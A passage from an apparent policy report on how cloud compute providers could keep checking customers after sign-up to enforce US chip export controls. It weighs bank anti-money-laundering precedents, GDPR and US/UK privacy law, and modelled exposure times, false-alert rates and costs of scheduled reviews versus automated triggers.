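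Santander never managed to connect this old system to its transaction monitoring, and a modern system should do better. The case still shows the risk of dropping scheduled checks before the triggers are complete.

It is hard to tell how many banks have moved to perpetual KYC. Surveys of adoption tend to come from companies that sell the software or advise on installing it, and a bank running one small pilot can count itself as an adopter. The law also limits how far some banks can go. FinCEN's position would let an American bank abandon scheduled reviews entirely, but the EU's coming rules will not allow banks there to do so.

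Claims about savings need the same caution. A figure such as 40% is a seller's or consultant's estimate unless somebody has published the bank's costs before and after the change, and the result depends heavily on how many alerts the new system produces. Suppose a bank spends 40,000 hours a year on 20,000 scheduled reviews, at two hours each. If software clears 60% of them without staff, 16,000 hours of work remain. If the software also raises 8,000 alerts that take an hour each, the total is 24,000 hours and the bank has saved 40%. If it raises 24,000 alerts, the bank has saved nothing, though it could restore the saving by closing alerts faster, as NatWest's investigators did.

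Santander's exemption presumably also saved money at first. But by 2017 the bank had concluded that it did not hold accurate information about what its small-business customers did, and had to go back through all their files.

### Do the checks reduce crime?

Most alerts don't lead to a suspicious activity report. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Because one report can cover several alerts, the share of alerts that contributed to a report was somewhat higher than 4%. Among banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one. The institute wants lighter rules, and police can use a report without telling the bank, so these figures probably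 make the system look worse than it is. But Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) similarly found that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of such reports further.

Good figures on how often a periodic review finds a change are scarcer. Santander's clean-up offers a few, and they vary with how the bank chose the accounts:

- A search on broad criteria picked out 2,549 small-business customers as possible money-transfer businesses. When the bank reviewed a sample, the large majority were not.
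- A narrower project in 2017 picked out 141 customers with suspicious characteristics. Santander had already closed or was closing 39 of the accounts, and it referred 48 more for possible closure, which makes 62% in all.
- In a sample of 51,600 business customers, the bank's industry code differed from the one in the company register for 38%. Some of these mismatches may mean little, because the two used different sets of codes.

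Reviewing everyone would presumably find fewer problems per file than the narrow search, but nobody knows what the narrow search missed.

Mule accounts are the bank version of lent compute accounts. Firms closed 238,396 suspected mule accounts in 2025, according to an FCA review reported by AMLP Forum, a site for anti-money-laundering professionals. This shows that banks can find such accounts in large numbers, but not what share they found, how long the accounts had operated or how many belonged to innocent people.

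There is little research on whether anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?*, argue that governments have made little effort to evaluate these rules as social scientists would evaluate any other policy. Ronald Pol's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimates that the rules help authorities intercept about 0.1% of criminal funds and cost businesses more than a hundred times what authorities recover. His estimate counts seized money but not any crime that the rules discouraged, and it relies on a guess at the total amount of criminal money.

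One study, *Drug Money and Bank Lending* by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, does find an effect on behaviour. After Colombia tightened its banks' anti-laundering controls in 2008, deposits fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking. The controls seem to have pushed some of the money out of the banks, but that does not mean drug sales fell.

That result would be more encouraging for export controls than it is for crime. A trafficker who leaves the banks can still spend cash, but a restricted company that loses access to a cluster of advanced chips no longer has the computing power the rule is meant to deny it, unless it finds another provider. Continuing checks could therefore work better for compute than for money laundering, even if they detected no more cases.

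### What carries over to compute

A compute provider has better measurements than either bank had, because it allocates the chips itself. It cannot mistake 760 GPUs for 64 the way NatWest's software mistook cash for cheques. Customer A's activity rose to 300 times what it had declared. For a customer approved for 64 GPUs, the same jump would mean an order for 19,200, which no provider would fill without talking to the customer first.

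The provider also has far fewer customers to watch than Santander. If it monitored its 220 large and medium customers and each set off two alerts a year, it would get about eight alerts a week. One or two people could examine those properly, whereas Santander's investigators started with a backlog of thousands.

However, detection mostly worked in the cases of Fowler Oldfield and Customer A. The failures came when somebody had to decide whether an explanation was believable, and metering does not help much with that. This decision may be harder for a compute provider because more money can be at stake. NatWest earned less than half a million pounds from Fowler Oldfield over several years and still let the man who looked after the customer explain away the alerts. A compute customer near BIS's limit can be worth $33 million a year, so whoever sold the contract should not also decide whether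 to believe the customer.

NatWest's experience also qualifies the earlier advice that a provider should update the approved amount whenever it accepts an explanation. Each accepted explanation makes the next alert less likely. A customer approved for 40 H100s could go to 60, 90, 135, 200 and 300 without ever growing by more than 50% at once. It would then have seven and a half times its original allocation and still be below the lowest fixed warning, at 379. Keeping the sign-up figure next to the current one and showing the reviewer every earlier alert takes almost no work.

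Santander's unfinished closures suggest another safeguard that would be easy to add. When a reviewer recommends restricting an account, the provider's system can set a date on which it will stop accepting new orders from that account unless a named person cancels the restriction. If nobody acted, the account would be restricted instead of staying open for another 18 months. Fowler Oldfield's two event-driven reviews are a reason for every review, whatever triggered it, to compare declared use with actual use.

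Other parts of the bank system have no counterpart for compute. The FCA can inspect a bank's files and fine it, which is the only reason the public knows about Customer A. BIS can ask data centers for information, but nobody routinely examines how they review their customers. Banks also report suspicions to a central agency, which can compare reports from different banks, and the law generally protects banks from being sued for reporting. A provider that suspects a customer of fronting for a restricted company can contact BIS, but there is no established reporting form, no equivalent legal protection in most places and no body that collects reports from providers in different countries. Supervisors and banks have also spent decades compiling lists of warning signs, such as false information at sign-up or turnover far above that of similar businesses. Lists for compute are a few years old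 and mostly come from researchers.

The bank cases provide the least evidence about ownership, which is the most important issue for export controls. Fowler Oldfield and Customer A stood out because they moved too much money, and neither case shows that a bank would have noticed a customer like Tessaline.

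## How far does data-protection law allow continuing checks?

EU law requires banks to keep checking their customers, so banks rarely have to defend the practice on privacy grounds. No EU law requires this of compute providers, so a provider in the EU must have its own justification for each check under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### What continuing checks leave behind

A provider can destroy its copy of a customer's passport after the sign-up check, but continuing checks create a record that grows for as long as the customer stays. The Department of Commerce's 2024 draft would have made providers log every access by a foreign customer and keep the log for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. If Tessaline has 12 administrators who each log in four times a day, 220 days a year, the log would gain 10,560 entries a year. If the firm left after ten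 years, the provider would hold 105,600 entries and could not delete the oldest until it was 12 years old.

Such a log shows who works at weekends, who spent March abroad and when somebody left the firm. If the provider also records what each person's machines were doing, the log shows which team has started a large project. A hostile government would want this information about a newspaper or an exiled opposition group. The three largest providers hold most of the market, so a few companies would keep these records on a large share of the organisations that rent computers. Police, litigants, thieves and the provider's own sales staff could find later uses for them. Most of the people in the log would be honest, because a restricted user can connect through a reseller's systems and leave only the reseller's address.

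This objection is serious for logs that track named people, but it has little force against a yearly search of a company register, from which the provider learns nothing about anyone's working day.

### Whose data the law protects

The GDPR applies to any provider established in the EU, whatever the nationality of the people whose data it handles. If Tessaline rented from a provider in Dublin, the law would protect its Singaporean director. It can also apply to providers elsewhere that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, so a Malaysian data center that tracked logins by engineers in Berlin might have to comply. Much of the renting by restricted companies happens in Southeast Asia, where the GDPR usually doesn't apply. Singapore's own privacy law largely excludes business contact information.

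The GDPR protects only people's data, so Tessaline's name, chip count, invoices and parent company fall outside it. It does cover the director's passport, the founders' shareholdings and an administrator's logins, even though they concern people only in their business roles. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in April 2025 that the names, signatures and contact details of people who represent companies are personal data. In 2016 it held that a changing IP address can be personal data if a website operator has legal means of finding out who used it.

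Because of this distinction, data-protection law is less of an obstacle to the 2026 export rule, whose headquarters test depends on facts about companies, than to Commerce's older draft, whose 25% test requires identifying individuals.

The law also treats account data and customer content differently. The provider decides why and how it uses identity records, bills and login records, so it is their "controller", the party legally responsible for them. For the X-rays that Tessaline uploads, the provider is normally a "processor" and may act only on the customer's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If the provider opened the files to check that Tessaline really was training X-ray software, it would become a controller of hospital patients' health data, with almost no lawful ground for holding it.

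The provider could not rely on the patients' names having been removed. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains that, under the draft, data that is personal for the controller is also personal for its processor. If Tessaline could still identify the patients, the scans would therefore be personal data for the provider too.

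Power, network and utilisation readings for a whole cluster mostly describe machines that a company rents, so they're unlikely to be personal data. That changes once the provider links them to the engineer who started the job.

### Why a US rule is not a legal ground

To use personal data, a provider needs at least one of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is a poor ground, because an engineer whose job requires the account can hardly refuse, and anyone who consents can withdraw their consent at any time. The contract ground covers only people who are party to the contract, which excludes Tessaline's engineers because Tessaline signed it and they did not.

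A BIS rule does not give a provider the GDPR's "legal obligation" ground for processing personal data, because Article 6(3) covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. In the preamble to its draft rule, Commerce maintained that the draft respected international obligations, either because the law did not protect the information or because the collection fell within exemptions. That was optimistic for people whom the GDPR protects, since the GDPR covers names and login records and an American regulation cannot supply the exemption.

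The EU forbids making funds or economic resources available to people on its own sanctions lists, which supports screening customers against those lists. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud providers to manage security risks, which supports watching for stolen passwords. Neither supports checking whether a customer's parent company is in Shenzhen, so a provider that wants to do this has to rely on "legitimate interests", the most flexible of the six legal grounds for processing personal data.

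### The balancing test

The EDPB adopted the final version of *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* on 10 November 2026. The guidelines set three conditions, and the provider must assess and document all of them before it starts processing the data.

A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a commercial company generally has no legitimate interest in collecting data to pass to the police. A provider therefore can't justify its logs by saying that they help American investigators, but it can cite its business interest in continuing to buy American chips and avoiding penalties. In its 2024 consultation draft of the same guidelines, the EDPB accepted that a company might have a legitimate interest in answering a foreign authority if refusal would bring sanctions under a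 foreign law that binds it.

A speculative interest does not justify collecting personal data, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *No More Default Setting* (2026). A hosting company with no advanced chips cannot collect the identities of its customers' owners now in case a future rule requires it.

A check fails the **necessity** test if the provider could achieve the same aim as effectively in a less intrusive way, even if the data would be useful. For example, the provider can use a registry extract to identify Tessaline's new holding company without collecting anyone's passport, and a country code to detect a login from abroad without recording the engineer's street.

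The provider then balances its interest against the effect on the people concerned, what they could reasonably expect, and any safeguards. The director of a firm renting 1,024 GPUs can expect questions about who owns it, since banks ask the same, but a junior engineer would not expect a cloud company to keep a history of her travels. Foley & Lardner add that a trivial interest justifies only an insignificant effect on individuals, so the case for any check is weaker when the customer rents four GPUs than when it rents a thousand.

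A provider that passes the test has further duties. People can object, and the provider must then show compelling reasons to continue. It must also tell people that it holds their data, normally within a month if it got the data from somebody else, unless telling them would take disproportionate effort. In principle, a provider in Dublin could have to notify a minority shareholder in Shenzhen.

A provider cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to use sensitive data or data about criminal convictions and offences. Sensitive data includes ethnic origin and biometric data used to identify someone, so a provider should never treat an administrator's surname as a sign of Chinese ownership. On a video call, a person should compare the face with the passport, because face-recognition software would need a separate exemption. Companies may generally use data about convictions and offences only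 where EU or national law authorises it, which could rule out parts of the intelligence reports on owners that Heim and colleagues suggested borrowing from banks.

### How much to collect and how long to keep it

Each purpose needs its own justification. The EDPB wrote in the 2024 draft that a general reference to "combating fraud" was too vague, and "compliance" is presumably too vague as well. A provider could instead state that it checks whether customers above a given size have a parent in a country covered by US chip controls. If it collected login records for security, it could not simply reuse them for that check, and it certainly could not give them to Tessaline's managers to track staff hours.

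Commerce's draft was less demanding on documents than on logs, letting a provider keep either a copy or a description of each identity document it relied on. A European provider should keep a description that records the type of document, the issuing country, the date and the member of staff who checked it. The draft also left out national identification numbers, which helps in Europe because each member state can set its own conditions for using them. It limited access to staff who needed the records and called for encryption or similar protection.

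The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but it allows companies to keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires. EU banks must generally keep customer-check records for five years after the relationship ends and then delete them. A cloud provider cannot rely on that rule, because the law that sets it doesn't cover cloud providers. To prove that it checked a customer, a provider can keep the result and the date.

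In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that German credit agencies could not keep data copied from the public insolvency register for longer than the register did. The agencies had kept entries about people's release from their debts for three years, although the register deleted them after six months. The judgment rested partly on the need to let former debtors start again, so it may not apply fully to shareholdings. It still suggests that a provider should not keep a record of every owner a customer has ever had.

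The location triggers suggested earlier would need only a list of approved countries and 30 days of records. For Tessaline's 12 administrators, that is about 960 entries instead of 105,600. Investigating a break-in can take longer, and France's regulator suggests keeping most security logs for six months to a year. The provider could keep its logs that long if it let only its security staff read them.

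The company must also carry out an impact assessment before any high-risk use of data. Regulators usually expect one when two warning factors are present, such as systematic monitoring and data about employees. Access-location monitoring involves both and would need an assessment, while a plain ownership alert probably would not. National regulators publish their own lists of high-risk uses. EU governments agreed in October 2026 to seek a single list, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations must wait until the European Parliament has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the present rules still apply.

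### Decisions by software

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, based on their explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law.

The Court of Justice read this broadly in a second judgment of December 2023. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In a February 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the court added that the person assessed can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result.

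Most compute customers are companies, which have no rights under Article 22. If software cuts off Tessaline, the firm has to seek a remedy under its contract. Article 22 does protect a freelance researcher who rents GPUs in her own name. It is less clear whether it protects a company's directors and owners. If a data vendor rates a director as high risk and the provider rejects every company with such a director, the vendor may count as making the decision after SCHUFA. A court would still have to find that losing the company's cloud account significantly affects the director personally.

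A human reviewer would solve the problem only if they had the time, access to the file and the authority to disagree with the software rather than approve whatever it suggests. NatWest's investigators lacked these. The automatic restriction proposed earlier in response to Santander's unfinished closures should be acceptable, because a human reviewer has to recommend it first.

### Requests from foreign governments

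Suppose BIS asks the Dublin provider for the login history of everyone on Tessaline's account. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) interprets, a foreign order for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The National Law Review's *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* (2025) points out that the request does not itself give the provider a legal basis or a ground for sending data abroad. The provider needs both, and both are hard to find for a bulk request. In an earlier opinion on the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that US providers hold abroad, the EDPB thought that the rights of the people concerned outweighed a company's wish to avoid sanctions.

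Reporting a specific suspicion is easier to defend. The EDPB's 2024 draft distinguished between companies that report a possible crime they happen to discover and companies that systematically gather data for the authorities. However, that passage mainly concerns European authorities, and a sale to a Shenzhen holding company is not a crime in Ireland. The provider would therefore still have to justify naming individuals to BIS.

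The Dublin provider may not need to name any people, because the ownership questions that chip suppliers must ask under the 2026 rule mostly concern companies. It can usually answer them with Tessaline's parent, its country and its TPP. The regional totals that Heim and Egan wanted every six months would contain no personal data.

Company data has some protection of its own. Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with EU or national law, for example on trade secrets. Without a treaty, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the order is specific and proportionate and a court in the requesting country can review the provider's objection. The provider may hand over only the minimum and must usually tell the customer first.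 A contract clause in which the customer agrees in advance to disclosure of its parent company and chip count would avoid most of these conflicts.

### Precedents from banking

European regulators have mostly accepted that a bank may monitor its own customers as the law requires, but they have objected to banks pooling the results. In 2022 the Dutch data-protection authority warned that a bill letting banks monitor payments together would open the way to unprecedented mass surveillance. The EDPB raised similar concerns in March 2023 about EU proposals for information sharing, including the risk that people would lose access to banking. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation allows information-sharing partnerships, but restricts them largely to higher-risk customers and requires an impact assessment first.

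The objection would apply if providers compared customer lists, as Egan and Heim suggested. Comparing company names raises little difficulty, but comparing lists of owners and administrators would be much like the Dutch scheme, without a statute to authorise it.

Banking also offers two precedents for giving customer data to foreign governments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. European regulators concluded in 2006 that SWIFT had broken data-protection law, and the transfers had no proper legal basis until an EU-US agreement in 2010. In *G.S.B. v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of privacy when Switzerland gave the US tax authorities a UBS customer's account details. The data in that case were purely financial, and the transfer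 was made under an agreement between the two governments, whereas no such agreement covers compute customers.

### American and British law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts disclosure by American providers much more than it restricts monitoring. A provider may analyse its own login and usage records and share them with other companies. It generally may not hand customer records to a government agency voluntarily, unless the customer consents, an emergency threatens life, or the provider needs to protect its own rights or property. Agencies can get names, session times, IP addresses and payment details with a subpoena. Other records require a court order, and the contents of files generally require a warrant.

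The training-run reports in Commerce's draft would have included customers' names and IP addresses. The Act has no explicit exception for reports under such a regulation, so a provider would have been wise to write the customer's consent into its contract. Providers should be more careful with clauses that let them read customers' files to classify their work, because the Act protects the contents of files that a provider holds solely to supply storage or processing, and a wider right of access may weaken that protection.

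Britain loosened its version of the GDPR with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A company no longer has to carry out the balancing test for certain "recognised" legitimate interests, which include preventing crime and protecting national security, but it must still show that using the data is necessary. This would help a London provider tracing a stolen password, since hacking is a crime in Britain. It would probably not help a provider checking whether customers have parent companies in Shenzhen, because exceeding a US chip limit is not a British offence. The Act also lets companies make most decisions by software alone if people can contest them and ask for a human review.

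### Four measures compared

This table assumes a provider in the EU.

| Measure | Personal data it needs | Strongest legal ground | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual identity refresh | Directors, owners and administrators | Legitimate interests | Collecting documents again when nothing has changed |
| Ownership alert | Any individuals named in the ownership chain | Legitimate interests, or sanctions law for EU lists | Filing everyone with a tiny stake |
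| Access-location monitoring | Each login by a named person | Security law for break-ins, legitimate interests for export control | Keeping years of employees' movements |
| Workload classification | Almost none at cluster level | Legitimate interests, if the provider links jobs to users | Opening customers' files |

The ownership alert is the easiest check to justify because it uses mostly company data, much of it public, and affects a few people who chose to own or run a business. It also matters most for the BIS rule. However, privacy law makes it harder to carry out, since the EU court's ruling on ownership registers closed a source that the provider might have used.

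The identity refresh comes next, as long as the provider asks only about changes. If two of Tessaline's 12 administrators are new, the provider needs to check only those two and can ask the firm to confirm the other ten.

Access-location monitoring is the hardest check to justify, at least for export control. It would probably be lawful for large accounts if the provider recorded countries instead of full addresses, deleted the raw records after 30 days and told administrators about the monitoring. Without those safeguards, the provider could defend keeping the logs for security but would struggle to defend using them to look for hidden Chinese users.

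Whether data-protection law allows workload classification depends almost entirely on its design. Labelling a cluster "training" or "serving" from power and network readings hardly involves the GDPR, but labelling each engineer's jobs raises the same problems as tracking logins. Reading the customer's files is almost impossible to justify. Classifiers still mislabel some jobs, so a person should check the result before anyone restricts an account.

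A size limit improves the case for all four. In the earlier example of a provider with 10,000 customers, only 220 rent more than 1.2 million TPP. Confining the refresh and the location checks to those customers would exempt the other 97.8%. The provider may still need to know the parent companies of its small customers, but it can get most of that information from company registers without keeping a file on anyone.

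## What does each design block, and at what cost?

Once a provider knows which checks are lawful, it can stop after the sign-up check, refresh customers' records on a schedule, rely on triggers, or combine a scheduled refresh with triggers. Triggers here include both events, such as a new owner, and behaviour that doesn't fit what the customer declared. The table rates each design against five ways a disqualified user gets or keeps access. "Sign-up check only" means that the provider does nothing afterwards, so a provider with a good abuse desk would do better against takeovers than that column suggests. The ratings are judgements drawn from the cases and arguments in earlier sections, not measurements.

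| Route | Sign-up check only | Scheduled refresh | Triggers | Refresh and triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity at sign-up | Partial: stops crude forgeries but not good papers | Weak: the same papers usually pass again | Partial: shared payers and logins can link false accounts | Partial: catches some long-lived accounts, few that last two days |
| Change of owner | None: the sale comes later | Good but late: a register search finds the new shareholder at the next review | Good where registers update quickly, none where the sale happens offshore | Best: the refresh asks about sales that no source reported |
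| Resale | Weak: relies on the customer's declaration | Weak: relies on an honest answer about subtenants | Partial: subtenants may work differently, but can connect through the reseller | Partial: a false answer and odd traffic together justify action |
| Lending or selling the account | None: the holder is genuine | Partial: sellers stop replying, lenders don't | Partial: a new device, country or payer may appear | Good: a suspicious login can prompt a live check |
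| Takeover by a thief | None: the file stays accurate | Weak: too slow, though a password reset may evict the thief | Good: automatic alerts can work within minutes | Good, almost entirely because of the triggers |

Adding a scheduled refresh to the triggers is more useful to a provider concerned about restricted companies, because a quiet change of owner may not set off any trigger. A provider concerned mainly about hackers has little reason to add one.

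### How long a disqualified customer keeps access

Exposure time, the period between a disqualifying change and its detection, is one way to compare a scheduled refresh with triggers. All the rates in this model are illustrative, because nobody has published detection rates for compute customers.

Suppose a provider reviews every customer once a year and each review catches every change. If changes happen at random times, the average change goes undetected for half the interval, or six months. A buyer who completes the purchase the day after a review goes undetected for nearly twelve months. If reviews catch only some changes, each miss adds another year. For an interval of T months and a chance d of catching the change at each review, the average time undetected is T/2 + T(1 − d)/d months. At d = 80%, the average for yearly reviews is nine months instead of six.

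Suppose a trigger fires for 60% of changes and the provider finds those within half a month. A refresh every three years finds the other 40% after 18 months on average. The overall average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 18, or 7.5 months, which is worse than the 6 months for a yearly refresh alone. To beat the yearly refresh, the trigger has to fire for more than about 69% of changes. Combining the 60% trigger with a yearly refresh cuts the average to 2.7 months. With no refresh, the provider never finds the other 40% unless the customer leaves or somebody complains.

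The model makes the three-year design look better than it is, because it assumes that the refresh catches every change the trigger missed. In practice, a sale that escapes the trigger is likely to escape the refresh too. A monthly search of the Singapore register would almost always reveal a new shareholder, but an offshore sale higher up the chain could escape both the search and a careless review. If each review catches only half of the 40% of changes that the trigger misses, the yearly refresh takes an average of 10.8 months to detect a change, and the trigger with a three-year refresh takes 21.9. The trigger would then have to fire for about 87% of changes for the three-year design to beat the yearly refresh.

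Average time to detection is also the wrong measure for some kinds of harm. A restricted company might want a cluster for a single 200-day training run. Under the first set of assumptions, a yearly refresh leaves 45% of changes undetected for longer than that, compared with 33% for the trigger with a three-year refresh, which stops most customers almost at once and a minority very late. A provider trying to prevent one long run might therefore choose the design with the worse average. The average is a better measure when the company is serving a finished model, because it then benefits from every extra month of access.

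### From months to computing

Exposure time can be converted into an amount of computing. The National Law Review explains that BIS's TPP figure is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion operations a second. A cluster of 758 H100s, just over BIS's limit, could perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, it would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in a month.

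A customer of that size could perform nearly 5 × 10^24 operations in six months of exposure, and about 6 × 10^24 in 7.5 months. Both totals are around a twentieth of 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the revoked Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a training run. For a customer just over BIS's limit, the choice between the two designs therefore matters little for training the largest models, but it determines how much computing a restricted company gets for everything else.

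A customer ten times that size, with 7,580 H100s, could reach 10^26 operations in a little over a year, so a yearly refresh might find the new owner only as the run was finishing. To hold the average exposure to the same 5 × 10^24 operations, the provider would have to review the customer about every five weeks. Full reviews that often would be unreasonable, but the provider could instead search the registers monthly and have the staff who already deal with the customer ask about its owners.

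### One correct alert in 37

Triggers also flag honest customers, which the exposure model leaves out. Suppose, again for illustration, that a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 undergo a disqualifying change in a given year. If its triggers catch 70% of those changes and wrongly flag 5% of the other customers, it gets 14 correct alerts and 499 false ones, so about one alert in 37 is right. To make half of the alerts correct, the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.14%.

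The 5% also needs a stated time period. If the triggers wrongly flag 5% of customers a month instead of 5% a year, the provider gets about 6,000 false alerts annually. Classifiers that judge each job are particularly prone to this problem because they run so often. A 3% error rate, applied every week to 220 customers, produces more than 340 wrong flags a year. Requiring the pattern to last several days before the trigger fires would remove many of them.

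Even so, the triggers use staff more efficiently than a refresh of everyone. A yearly refresh takes 10,000 reviews to find 20 changes, or 500 reviews each, while the triggers take 513 reviews to find 14, or about 37 each. Combining the triggers with a three-year refresh takes about 3,850 reviews a year. At 70% sensitivity, the combination's average exposure is 5.8 months, slightly shorter than with the yearly refresh.

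Customers can accept a routine yearly form more easily than a question that implies suspicion. Staff who find nothing wrong in 36 of every 37 alerts may start closing them by habit, as NatWest's investigators did.

A cheap automated check helps with both problems. The provider's software could look up each flagged customer in company registers and payment records before staff see the alert. If this removed 90% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones, staff would see about 63 alerts a year, 12 or 13 of them true.

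### What Commerce's estimate counts

The Department of Commerce estimated that its 2024 draft rule would cost US providers between $276,633 and $171.7 million a year in total, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is so wide mostly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It assumed that 20 providers would have to run a programme for its low estimate and 1,837 for its high one. The higher count includes every company that the Census Bureau classes as a telecommunications reseller, although Commerce thought most of those would probably be unaffected. Commerce's figures for a provider that did everything in the draft add up to about $18,000 a year at the low end and $97,000 at the high end.

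Most of the total comes from implementing and updating identification programmes. Commerce estimated that implementing them would cost $77,880 to $71.5 million a year. It allowed 20 minutes of an operations manager's time, priced at $39, for each identification, and assumed that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year covered by the rule. Updating the programmes would cost another $97,440 to $72.8 million.

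That second item is Commerce's estimate for revising each provider's own written programme one to three times a year, with 20 to 80 hours of a manager's time and 16 to 24 hours of a lawyer's for each revision. Its calculation for identification covers only new accounts. The draft also called for periodic verification of existing customers, but Commerce did not estimate the cost of those checks.

If a provider opens 1,000 accounts a year and customers stay for five years, it has about 5,000 open accounts at any time. Rechecking them all annually would cost $195,000 even at $39 each, five times what Commerce allowed that provider for identification. Twenty minutes is also optimistic for checking a company with a holding company above it and a parent in another country.

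Commerce also described implementation as including secure record-keeping, annual reports and comparisons with government lists, but its calculation includes only the 20 minutes. It left out foreign resellers' costs because foreign companies would bear them. The calculation also omits ownership databases, alert software, the customer's time and lost sales.

Some of its assumptions have the opposite effect. Commerce assumed that every covered company would write and run its own programme, although some would adopt another provider's or obtain an exemption. It also believed that many providers already collected most of the information.

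Commerce lacked the data to put a value on the benefits. Its estimate therefore doesn't show how many attackers or restricted companies the spending would stop, so a provider cannot use it to choose between designs.

Comments on the November 2026 rule may provide newer figures. Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million TPP threshold and the combining of linked sites as key issues for companies to comment on. Both affect how many customers a data center has to check.

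### Checking only the largest customers

The table below uses the same provider with 10,000 customers and the same illustrative rates. It assumes that a proper review takes four hours of a manager's time at Commerce's figure of $118 an hour, or $472. In the last column, the provider checks only the 220 customers that rent more than 1.2 million TPP, which account for 4 of the 20 disqualifying changes.

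| Design | Average exposure | All 10,000 customers | 220 largest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly refresh | 6 months | 10,000 reviews, $4.7 million | 220 reviews, $104,000 |
| Triggers alone | Half a month for 70% of changes, no limit for the rest | 513 reviews, $242,000 | 14 reviews, $6,400 |
| Triggers and three-year refresh | 5.8 months | 3,846 reviews, $1.8 million | 87 reviews, $41,000 |
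| Triggers and yearly refresh | 2.2 months | 10,513 reviews, $5.0 million | 234 reviews, $110,000 |

With 10,000 customers, the choice of design changes the cost by millions of dollars, and the three-year backstop looks attractive. For the 220 large customers, moving from the backstop to the strongest design costs an extra $69,000 a year and cuts average exposure by more than half. A provider that checks only large customers therefore has hardly any financial reason to economise on the checks. These figures leave out the cost of building the triggers, which could exceed the cost of the reviews for a very small provider, so such a provider might do better with a yearly refresh alone.

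Narrowing the scope also raises the share of alerts that are correct, to about one in five in the last column, but only because the example assumes that large customers change owners more often than others. If the 220 large customers changed owners no more often than everyone else, the provider would get fewer false alarms, but the share of correct alerts would stay just as low.

The provider does not check the 16 changes among small customers. If each of those customers rents 20 H100s, they have 320 in total, less than half of BIS's limit. If each rents 74, they have 1,184, well above the limit if BIS adds restricted customers together. Automatic register searches for the small accounts would cover part of that risk without staff review.

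A size limit makes little sense for cybercrime, since an attack may need only a few cheap servers. The Department of Commerce similarly rejected an exemption for small providers, arguing that malicious actors could use such providers to attack the wider network.

Who counts as a large customer will also change. BIS's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to the National Law Review. The 2026 limit is less than half of that, though BIS measures it differently. Customers also need fewer of the newer chips to pass a given limit. A customer passes 1.2 million TPP with 76 H100s or only 23 B300s, so the group of 220 will grow as customers upgrade unless the provider raises its limit.

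### Suspending an honest customer in the middle of a run

Reviews cost hundreds of dollars each, but a wrong decision can cost far more. At $5 per chip-hour, leaving 1,024 GPUs idle for a week wastes about $860,000. With triggers on its 220 largest customers, the provider in the example would get about 11 false alerts a year. If one of these led to a week-long suspension of a customer renting 1,024 GPUs, the loss would be about eight times the annual cost of refreshing all 220 customers. Whether the provider or the customer bore the loss would depend on their contract.

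Developers usually save copies of a model's state during training, called checkpoints, so a suspended customer may lose only the hours of work since the last one. This requires the provider to keep the stored files and give the same chips back. If the provider has rented the chips to somebody else, the customer could wait months for another cluster. Checkpoints don't help customers who serve finished models, because their users, such as a hospital that relies on Tessaline's software, need the service that day.

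Judging by the exposure figures, the provider can usually ask questions before cutting off access. Two more weeks of access to 758 H100s would give a restricted company about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half a percent of a 10^26-operation training run. The provider could tell the customer that its access will end on a given date unless it answers. An honest customer would have time to respond, and a dishonest one would gain little from the extra time. If the provider suspects a stolen password, though, it should lock the login at once and apologise later if it was wrong.

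Export law gives providers less room to wait. A provider that keeps serving a customer in full while it investigates strong evidence of a Shenzhen parent takes a legal risk. BIS allows no licence exceptions under the new control, according to the National Law Review, and the 90-day transition covers only data centers that were already serving restricted companies when BIS published the rule. A customer that changes hands in 2027 would therefore get no transition period, and a correct alert could interrupt the work of people who did nothing wrong.

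Cutting the customer's allocation would often be enough. If Tessaline's 1,024 GPUs are H100s, its provider could take back 267 and leave 757, totalling just under 12 million TPP. This works only if no other restricted customers count towards the limit and Tessaline is not the data center's main user. The training run would slow down by about a quarter or somewhat more, which is much better for the customer than stopping.

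### Customers who move to a provider that doesn't ask

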